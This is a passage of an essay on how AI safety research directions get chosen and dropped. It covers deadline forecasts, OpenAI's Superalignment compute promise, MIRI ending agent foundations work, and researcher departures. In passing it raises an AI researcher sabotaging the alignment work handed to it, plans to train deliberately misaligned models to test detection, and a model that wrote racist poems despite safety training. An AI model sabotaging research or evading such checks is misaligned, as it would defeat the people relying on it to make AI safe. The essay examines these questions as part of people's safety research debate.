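The deadline can also keep moving. A founder who believes every year that five years remain will refuse the test every year. If she first refused in 2017, her group would have produced nine units by 2026, while testing would have produced an average of 11.2. Each refusal was reasonable given what she believed at the time. But by 2022 her first forecast had failed, and she should have considered being less confident in the next one. She would still have had reason to take it seriously, because a short forecast can be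 right even after several have failed.

Urgency also makes evidence scarcer. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to write. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organization Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Both have a point, but a direction whose supporters never write up their results will look weaker to the next leader who considers it. Transformer reports that research is concentrated in a few small clusters rather than spread more widely.

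Leaders usually know more than junior staff about what AI companies are planning, so deferring to leaders' timelines can be sensible. Deferring becomes a problem when leaders keep their evidence private, perhaps because they consider it an infohazard. A researcher can then dispute the timeline only by questioning the leaders' judgement, as Jessica Taylor found at MIRI.

### Taylor's essay on timelines

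Two years after leaving MIRI, Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), which argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people towards short timelines. She worried about the argument that someone else will build human-level AI soon, so "we" must build it first to make it safe, and must discuss strategy in private. She thought such claims usually relied on frightening stories, with little evidence. She added that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing.

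One critic of Taylor's essay objected that by using the word "scam" she treated honest but biased reasoning as fraud, and that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Another reader thought long timelines were the dominant view in AI research, where people associated short ones with hype and feared losing funding when the hype ended. A researcher Taylor had quoted agreed with much of the essay but said she had taken him slightly out of context, and she added a note about this.

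These objections weaken her case about the field as a whole, but a small group within it can have the opposite bias. A safety nonprofit whose founder expects AI soon could pressure its staff to agree even while most machine-learning professors think the founder is foolish.

A commenter who worked for MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity made two points about research strategy. The first was that people can take a date seriously without thinking it likely. Someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease may have good reason to act, because waiting could be harmful. An outsider who sees a group preparing for AI within ten years may wrongly conclude that its members are confident about the date. This is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but not to drop everything else. A 5% chance that only three years remain is far too low to rule out the test in the example.

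The second point was that some evidence about timelines is dangerous to share. If someone expects AI soon because two technologies would work well together, explaining this could help somebody combine them. Another reader suggested that people could still publish their probabilities for different dates and say how much these depended on undisclosed reasons. Taylor proposed showing the evidence to a third person whom both sides trust. A researcher could learn something about how firm a date is from either method, and the second could work inside a small organization.

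The discussion also produced a definition of urgency that favours slow research. A job is urgent when the time left is close to the time it will take. Bread due in an hour is more urgent than coffee due in fifteen minutes if the baker has to heat the oven now and the coffee takes only ten minutes to make. By this definition, a theory that needs eight years should come before an experiment that needs one, if eight years remain.

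Six years after the essay, one commenter returned to admit that they had badly underestimated AI's practical and economic impact and that its boosters had been broadly right in 2019. That counts against Taylor's scepticism about timelines, but it is little evidence about whether people at MIRI had been free to question them, since a group can pressure people to accept a true belief.

Taylor wasn't a neutral observer. She later described herself as a "dissident" in 2017 who had tried to gather people into a splinter group. She also wrote that, after she had left, a representative of a funding organization told her that her new group was more likely to get money if she wrote fewer "accusatory" posts, though she wasn't sure she believed this.

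### Work that AI could finish

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disputes the usual assumption in deadline arguments that research is worthless if humans don't finish it in time. He expects AI systems to take over some alignment research once they are capable enough, and people will then need to tell them what to work on. A partly developed theory would let people give better instructions and rely less on the AI's own judgement. Even a direction that humans would need decades to finish could therefore be worth starting.

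Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control are more likely to be useful soon anyway. His argument also doesn't depend on timelines being long. In the example with three years left, testing the alternative loses 1.4 units of ordinary research, so it would be worthwhile if it gave AI researchers a head start worth more than that.

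Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, thought short timelines still reduce the value of such research, probably by a factor of ten. He argued that it takes time away from work on existing AI systems and governance, and that if agent foundations is on the wrong track, passing it on to AI could entrench bad ideas. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have invested years in slow research want to believe it still matters. That suspicion is reasonable, but a founder who has invested years in a fast agenda has a similar motive to believe that time is short.

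A more basic objection is that people might not be able to trust the AI meant to finish the work. Nesov's plan needs an AI capable enough to advance a difficult theory and honest enough not to sabotage it. But relying on AI to finish interpretability or control research has the same weakness, so the objection is not a strong reason to prefer those directions.

The rest of the discussion under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* was about who would decide what the AI works on. Nikola Jurkovic argued that a company's AI agents probably wouldn't pursue a direction its leaders didn't respect, unless the agents saw its value themselves and persuaded the leaders, so he concluded that researchers should focus on making their work credible. He also expected companies to hire human experts to supervise the agents, and thought people without recognized credentials or good relations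 with those companies would be less likely to be hired. This gives a researcher with an unpopular agenda a new reason not to criticize an AI company.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought company leaders would matter much less, because several companies compete closely and if just one sold access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, outsiders could use it for whatever research they liked. They would mainly need to learn how to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies have far more compute than outsiders and would probably keep much of it for their own projects once AI could automate research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models to the public because the models were too dangerous or more profitable to keep. If progress sped up enough, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with models as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

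Automation could let researchers pursue directions that no leader wants to fund if Wentworth is right, or give a few companies more control over research than any founder has now if Teixeira and Ruthenis are right.

### Automated research as a reason to narrow

AI companies can also make automating alignment research an agenda of its own. If AI will soon do this research faster than people can, the best use of the remaining time may be to build and check the AI researcher. A slow project then competes with both the current agenda and the work a thousand automated researchers might do later.

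Ngo wrote in 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have pushed hard to automate alignment research over the previous year. He expects that Leike, who has favoured the idea for many years, played a significant part. Ngo objects that making AI better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that people trying this a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ngo criticises Anthropic from outside the company, and it is unclear how many researchers have changed projects because of this push.

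Other researchers think it is too early to hand alignment research to an automated researcher. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees that alignment is already good enough for this. He doesn't think one clever idea is all that alignment is missing, and he wants ways to turn more compute into improvements in honesty, obedience to users' intentions, monitoring and the alignment of many AI agents working together. Someone who shares this view would keep humans working on alignment for longer, but might still see little use for a new mathematical theory of agency.

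The same forecast can support the opposite choice. Jurkovic suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. A group that followed this advice would work on concepts now and leave large experiments to AI later, which would favour agent foundations over much of prosaic alignment. But he also noted that engineering-heavy results might win more credibility, so the advice isn't decisive.

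Automated research still requires choosing between directions, a task that Bowkis and colleagues counted among those that are hard to supervise. An AI making this choice might have learned from existing papers that the popular agendas are the serious ones. Its recommendation could then look like independent support for those agendas, even though the AI was only repeating the field's earlier choices.

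### How far apart the forecasts are

Experts disagree about timelines by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project began their update for the first quarter of 2026 by reminding readers that they had promised to change their forecasts in both directions. A founder who relies on one of their dates should expect it to change. The commenter on *Broad timelines* gave a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

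Others expect to wait several decades. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, doesn't think current trends mean AI must automate everything within two or three years. He doubts that AI will set off a runaway acceleration just by improving its own software, and he expects AI agents to have serious trouble with things people find easy.

The invented test produces an average gain under both of these forecasts. With 20 years left, it gains 8.8 units. The commenter's odds correspond roughly to a 25% chance that two years remain, a 25% chance of four and a 50% chance of ten. Testing loses 2 units in the first case, loses 0.8 in the second and gains 2.8 in the third, for an average gain of 0.7. Even someone who sees an even chance that AI will automate its own development within five years should therefore run the test, unless work in the two shorter scenarios is worth more than twice as much as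 work in the ten-year one.

In 2026, Ngo advised alignment researchers to "panic less about short timelines", which he thinks would help some of them become independent enough of the field to consider other approaches. He also writes that human-level AI is now much closer than when Paul Christiano was developing the idea of prosaic alignment, so his advice doesn't depend on AI being far away. He recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. If twenty organizations each think human-level AI is equally likely to take three years or ten, and all of them plan for three, none will have started the slower work if it takes ten. As in Zollman's model, the field would then never learn whether the neglected option was better.

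A founder who wants to use a deadline fairly could write down her probabilities for several dates, and what would change them, before she reads the next proposal. If she gives 50% to three years and 50% to ten, a researcher proposing a two-year test can show her that it would leave one year to use the result in the first case and eight in the second. She can still refuse because she thinks the idea has only a 5% chance of working, but then they can discuss whether that estimate is right.

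## Who gets compute, staff and budget

Leaders can praise a research direction and still not give it the chips or salaries it needs. This gives researchers less to dispute than when a founder rejects a proposal because of a forecast that time is short. In 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team and MIRI's agent foundations team lost their support within weeks of each other. Superalignment needed a lot of compute, while agent foundations needed little besides salaries, and this difference greatly affected what their members could do afterwards.

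### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the new team. The plan required a lot of compute because the team meant to build an automated alignment researcher and to train misaligned models on purpose to check whether its methods caught them.

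In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (May 2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its computing power came from a regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. They said researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

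The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned that May, days after Sutskever announced he was leaving. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they reached a "breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

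Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety. In Kahn's summary, they wanted to emphasize testing models already in development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and thought empirical understanding could guide their next steps. This view is defensible, and many people outside OpenAI share it. But they stated it after the team had gone, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the compute.

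Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so outsiders can't check what they knew. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the team may have suffered for its leader's part in a boardroom fight unrelated to the merits of its research. If the other source is right, OpenAI may simply have promised more than it was willing to spend.

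### How much was 20%?

OpenAI's wording was ambiguous. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The South China Morning Post paraphrased the promise without the words "to date", so it could be read as a fifth of all the compute OpenAI acquired until 2027. Leike shortened it in a tweet to "20% of compute", which he called "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

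These readings differed widely because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The table applies three readings of the promise to those estimates, taking the 2023 figure as the compute OpenAI had "secured to date".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,700,000 |
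| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| 20% of that year's total | 20,600 | 77,200 | 340,000 |

The percentages in brackets are shares of that year's total. By 2025, someone who expected a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have expected 66 times as much as someone who expected 5% of the 2023 stock. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its products, so even the larger fixed amount would have been about 2.4% of the compute it used for research and development.

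The figures are rough because Epoch AI estimates the compute a company uses, whereas "secured" could also cover chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Counting those chips would make the promise larger, but the percentages would still shrink just as quickly.

Because its compute was growing, OpenAI could also give up a smaller share of it by delaying. If it had given the team 1% of the 2023 stock in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the fourth, that 17% would have equaled only 1% of its total compute in 2025. Giving up the same chips in 2023, when every team wanted them, would have been a real sacrifice. But researchers who had to wait until 2027 to run a large experiment would have lost the chance to run it in 2023 and use the results to shape three more years of work.

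On the slowest schedule the promise allowed, OpenAI hadn't broken it when it disbanded the team, since more than three years remained. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a problem, not strictly to one team, and said it expected "many teams" to contribute. The promise was so loose that the researchers had very little to appeal to when executives refused their requests. A promise of at least 10,000 chips from January would have been smaller than the one most readers imagined, but the team could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

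### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI later disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the adviser Miles Brundage left, according to the Obsolete newsletter. In early 2026 the company also broke up its mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer describes that team's job as promoting the company's mission, so its breakup is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats technical research agendas.

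The changes in summer 2026 affected more people. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, as its head of safety systems was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organization report to a research leader. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk separately.

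Moving safety researchers closer to the people who train models may get them more compute and earlier access. It also lets one executive shift resources from a slow safety project to a promising capabilities project within a single budget, and it leaves outsiders without a separate team to watch. To tell which of these effects a reorganization had, someone would need to know what the researchers worked on and how many chips they had before and after it.

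No AI company appears to have published how it divides compute or staff between safety agendas. The available numbers from 2025 and 2026 measure other things:

- Epoch AI splits a company's compute only between research and development and serving customers.
- Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, makes a rough estimate that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.
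- *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of each company's research from its publications, but warns that this has a "dubious" connection to the true share.
- The Next Web's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work.

The last figure is quite different from the old promise it resembles. OpenAI could spend a fifth more on monitoring, which may be an excellent use of compute, without giving any compute to an unfashionable research direction.

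### How a lack of resources becomes a lack of results

Refusing compute can end a direction without anyone arguing against it. Suppose a company divides its safety compute between two equally good directions, A and B, and B starts with 40%. At each quarterly review, the company splits the next quarter's compute in proportion to the results each direction has just produced. If results grow as compute to the power k, then each review changes the ratio of B's compute to A's as follows:

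new ratio = (old ratio)^k.

When k is 2, doubling the compute quadruples the results, which is roughly what happens with experiments that reveal little until they are large. When k is ½, each extra chip adds less than the one before.

| B's share of the compute | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After one review | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| After two reviews | 47% | 40% | 16% |
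| After three reviews | 49% | 40% | 4% |

When k is 2, B almost disappears within nine months, even though it is as good as A and the company applies the same rule to both. Comparing results per chip wouldn't save B. In the first quarter, A would produce one and a half times as much per chip as B, only because A's experiments are bigger. A manager looking at these numbers would have good reason to think B was the weaker direction.

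Real managers can look beyond last quarter's results. They may also be right to refuse a large experiment to an idea that showed nothing in small ones, because many such ideas show nothing at full size either, and no company can test them all at that scale. But somebody has to decide in advance which ideas deserve one full-size test. A fixed allocation for several years does this by letting a team run its large experiment before anyone judges the results. OpenAI's promise could have worked that way, but once the team's compute came out of the quarterly budget, the team had to compete for it again every three months.

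Research directions that depend on large-scale training are the most exposed to decisions about compute. Examples include testing oversight methods on the most capable models and training large models to misbehave in order to see whether anyone can detect it. Interpretability researchers can do some of their work on small models, and agent foundations researchers mostly need time and colleagues.

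Compute also determines whether researchers can continue a research direction at another organization. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per H100, renting 20,600 of them costs about $360 million a year. Resolution, a large new nonprofit that works mainly on alignment theory, has a total grant of $160 million, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs. So a team that needs as much compute as the Superalignment team could realistically move only to another big AI company, while a theorist needs just one willing funder.

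### Agent foundations leaves MIRI

Finding that funder can still take a long time. MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, but by 2020 the work was no longer its top priority. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still planned to do research but expected policy and communications to matter more. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

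Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky originally set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. According to the newsletter, they became increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in time because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status and raise its own restricted funding. They decided against both, and the newsletter doesn't include their reasons.

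In a comment on the announcement, a MIRI staff member wrote that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member was glad the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research and was open to sponsoring more.

One reader thought this conflicted with MIRI's campaign for a halt to AI development. The reader argued that a halt is meant to gain time for something, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on the problems people would then need to solve. The staff member answered that MIRI was open both to projects that would be valuable only if a halt happened and to projects that didn't depend on one. This doesn't answer the objection for agent foundations, which seems an obvious example of the first kind.

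Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They came to think that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money and set their agenda freely, than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. This is a fair argument for separating, because a team that stays under sceptical leaders may keep its salaries but still lose new hires, attention and eventually its good people.

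The break was hard on the researchers, however. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), team member Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time that year taking part in MIRI's decision and then applying for grants and jobs. A version of the loop also affects theorists, because those who spend months on applications have fewer results to put in them.

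The research direction survived, and in 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined Resolution together with Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, who had worked alongside Thomas Kwa on Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes projects on concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on the foundations of game theory. The first two build on Condensation and Understanding Trust, which members of the group worked on after leaving MIRI, though it is unknown how much more they would have done with two uninterrupted years.

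Gillen also agrees with MIRI that agent foundations, like most safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He differs from MIRI's leaders mainly in thinking that someone should keep working on the theory anyway. The disagreement is therefore more about who should pay for agent foundations than about its merits. This fits the view that each organization can be single-minded as long as others choose differently.

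To allow for such differences within one organization, Resolution will give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own agendas and hiring. Its founders believe that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", because urgent work on current systems draws people in even if they joined to do something else. The founders were competing with those companies for recruits when they wrote this, which gave them a reason to say it, but they also admitted that the same could happen at Resolution. Gillen expects his team to disagree with other parts of Resolution about priorities, and says Resolution plans to publish some of those discussions.

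### The four tests

**Stated criteria.** MIRI had a clear criterion, which was whether the work would produce significant results in time. Its leaders may not have held their other projects to the same standard, since a worldwide halt to AI development is also a long shot, though they may reasonably have thought it the better one. At OpenAI, the only criterion anyone had stated in advance was the 20% compute commitment, and nobody had defined it. Kahn's sources didn't describe any reasons given for the refusals. To apply Martin's double standard test, OpenAI could compare how often it refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute in those ten months with how often it refused everyone else's. If it refused product teams just as often, scarcity would explain the refusals.

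MIRI's leaders knew the research well because they had started it, and Demski confirms that the team could engage with the decision. OpenAI's executives also knew what the Superalignment team wanted, because it kept asking. According to Kahn's sources, the team lacked influence because Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win compute for it, never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. If OpenAI had been judging the team's proposals on their merits, the team shouldn't have needed a co-founder to present them.

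**Personal consequences.** There is no sign that MIRI punished anyone for defending agent foundations, though its researchers lost their jobs and defending the work took time. Sutskever lost his position at OpenAI over the vote to fire Altman, not for favouring a research agenda. Leike never said that OpenAI had penalized him for arguing. But OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing it. The provision still gave people a strong reason not to discuss publicly how their research had lost its compute.

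**New evidence.** OpenAI's quarterly reviews gave the Superalignment team regular chances to reopen the question, but the team lacked the resources to run the experiments that would have produced the most persuasive evidence. After May 2024, the team no longer existed. MIRI didn't name a theoretical result that would have changed its leaders' minds. But it gave up on agent foundations because of the speed of AI progress, so it ought to reconsider that decision if governments agree to the halt MIRI is campaigning for, which would allow time for slow research again.

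## What departures show

Jan Leike left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities, but few departures are explained in as much detail. Researchers also leave for money, family or a better offer, and many say little about why. A departure is good evidence of suppression only if the person favoured a particular research direction, argued for it, and left because they didn't get a fair hearing. The table sorts six cases.

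| Who left | Reason given | Documented research disagreement? | Argued inside first? | What became of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI, 2020–2021 | Their own vision of how to build AI safely | Partly, mixed with a fight over authority | Yes | Became a company, while OpenAI also kept scaling up its models |
| Paul Christiano, from OpenAI, January 2021 | To return to theory | No dispute, though he thought other places suited theory better | No sign of it | Continued at a new nonprofit |
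| Miles Brundage, from OpenAI, October 2024 | Freedom to publish, independence | Over limits on publishing, not an agenda | Yes | OpenAI split up his team, and he planned to continue at a nonprofit |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure on values | No | Not known | He named none |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | Racing and the risk of extinction | No | Not known | He named none |
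| Geoffrey Irving, from the UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Family | None with the institute | Does not apply | He started a new nonprofit |

### The founders of Anthropic

The split that produced Anthropic looks most like a research dispute, but its leader already had influence over research at OpenAI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and he thinks he and Ilya Sutskever probably set its research direction. He wanted to build larger models and do safety research on them, which OpenAI was already doing. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he and his sister described this as a "focused bet" they had been making inside a larger organization. They wanted an organization that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind, and seven people left OpenAI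 to start one.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said OpenAI's leaders generally accepted that more computation and data would keep improving AI, but he and his colleagues felt the leaders weren't serious enough about building such a powerful technology properly. He denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed commercialization, though he said people argued a lot about how to handle the deal. A press report quoted in Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, attributes the split to differences over direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Both accounts could be true, since those who left could have accepted the deal and still disagreed over its effects on the company.

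The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that the journalist Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence that safety mattered in the split. She also found personal slights and a struggle between Amodei and Greg Brockman over the language-model projects, in which Amodei apparently tried to minimize Brockman's influence. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reports that Amodei offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, and that OpenAI refused both conditions.

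Those conditions concern authority. OpenAI does not seem to have kept the founders' agenda short of staff or compute, and they had built GPT-3 there. eWeek also reports that Sam Altman accused the Amodeis of organizing negative feedback about him to the board, and that the confrontation ended in a shouting match. If so, arguing internally had personal consequences, but the argument seems to have been mostly about who should run OpenAI and how.

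### Leaving to do different work

Christiano left at almost the same time for another reason. In his 2021 *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, he said he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He had always expected to go back to theory, and would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure from OpenAI hadn't made him the alignment team's manager.

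He didn't say that OpenAI had rejected any of his proposals. The applied alignment team he had helped build continued under Leike, and he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do that kind of work. This looks like a sensible division of labour.

But the other departures did affect him. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less reason to stay and more reason to talk to outsiders. Departures can therefore lead to more departures without any new disagreement. If five people resign within a few months, one may have left over a disagreement and the other four because they missed their colleagues.

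Brundage's case is closer to suppression because he did describe losing chances to publish. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of them, but for him they had "become too much".

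He also said he was leaving because he wanted to be less biased, lacked time for some of his research, and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. OpenAI moved his team's economists under its new chief economist and everyone else to other teams. His work was on policy, so his departure is weak evidence of how OpenAI chose between alignment agendas.

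A researcher who later left OpenAI made a sharper version of the same complaint. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that some experts and insiders, speaking anonymously to WIRED, suggested that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on the economic downsides of AI. OpenAI replied that its research covers disruptions as well as benefits. By Martin's double standard test, OpenAI's reviewers were judging papers by their conclusions if they delayed or blocked papers about job losses more often than equally careful papers about productivity gains.

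### Sharma and Coxon

Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026 attracted far more attention, but neither supports a claim about research agendas. Sharma led the company's safeguards research team. According to NDTV (2026), he wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no specifics and didn't name any research direction that Anthropic had suppressed, and people who connected the letter to a rushed product were guessing. One of his last projects there was about how AI assistants might make people less human, a subject that could reflect badly on Anthropic's own product.

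Coxon made specific criticisms, but about something else. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety research was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. He was concerned that AI could kill everyone, and he left the industry.

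He also gave up money. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before the first of his Anthropic equity was due to vest. This makes it easier to believe he was sincere, but a sincere warning about extinction isn't evidence that Anthropic rejected a research proposal unfairly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. So at least one senior researcher felt able to say this while working there. A junior researcher might not have felt as free, and someone who speaks openly about extinction may still keep quiet about a manager's favourite project. If Anthropic has no plan, its choice of agenda matters more, because it can't be very confident about which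 research directions to drop.

### Ordinary turnover

Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He calls the institute his favourite job so far and will keep advising it. Without this explanation, his departure could look like evidence of suppression, because he left to start an alignment nonprofit and has criticized "groupthink" in safety research. But the groupthink he describes is at AI companies, which he had left more than two years earlier.

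He didn't leave those companies over groupthink either. When he quit Google DeepMind, he still thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, and he expected to set it aside to advise on policy. He now calls that a bad take. Reading his current opinions into his resignation would suggest a research dispute that he says he didn't have at the time.

Suppose a safety team has twenty researchers, and 15% of them leave each year for reasons unrelated to its agenda. The chance that at least one leaves in a year is 96%. If suppression doubled the turnover to 30%, the chance would be over 99.9%. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from a single unexplained departure. Exactly five departures would be about 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate. Exactly ten would be about 150 times as likely if people decided independently, but Christiano's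 experience suggests that they don't.

OpenAI's losses in 2024 were closer to the last case. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Fortune reported that August that more than half of the staff focused on the safety of human-level AI had left within a few months. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation. But the departures followed a boardroom fight, a dispute over compute and a loss of trust in Altman, and we can't tell from the number of departures how much each contributed. Obsolete also notes that most of OpenAI's staff had changed in under a year. Because the company had grown by nearly 1,000 people to 1,700, more than half its staff would have been new even if nobody had left.

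People on the other side of these disputes left too. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* lists Mira Murati and Bob McGrew among the executives who announced their departures in September 2024. Both were reportedly involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute. Their departures suggest that a resignation alone doesn't show that someone left in protest.

### A gap in the record

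Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024 a group that included current and former OpenAI staff complained about the company's restrictive non-disparagement terms. OpenAI had by then withdrawn its threat to the vested shares of former staff who criticized it. The terms make earlier silence hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and praised it politely may have had no complaint, or may have had a lot of money at stake. Nobody has published a list of who signed, so outsiders can't correct for this. Brundage left after the withdrawal, so his mild tone is better evidence of what he thought, though former staff can still own shares or want to stay on good terms with the company.

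### What the organization loses and the field gains

A research direction can lose its best advocate even if he leaves for unrelated reasons. Irving told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had disagreed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, it would keep behaving well. Irving expected an abrupt change as AI passed human level, after which none of the training data would apply.

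Part of Irving's distrust came from a DeepMind project called Sparrow. The team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they later trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would be less likely to fail this way. Irving accepted that they may generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

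Irving suspects that "evaporative cooling" helps explain why people at AI companies are more optimistic than he is. A liquid cools as its hottest molecules escape, and a company may similarly become more optimistic on average as its sceptics leave. Researchers at those companies also see the newest models, so their optimism might come from better evidence. But whatever Irving's reasons for leaving OpenAI and DeepMind, each was left with one fewer experienced sceptic.

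Amodei thinks leaving persuades people better than arguing does. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called arguing with someone else's vision "incredibly unproductive" and recommended leaving with people you trust and pursuing your own. If it works, he said, others will copy it. For example, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within months after Anthropic published a policy of adding safeguards as its models became more dangerous.

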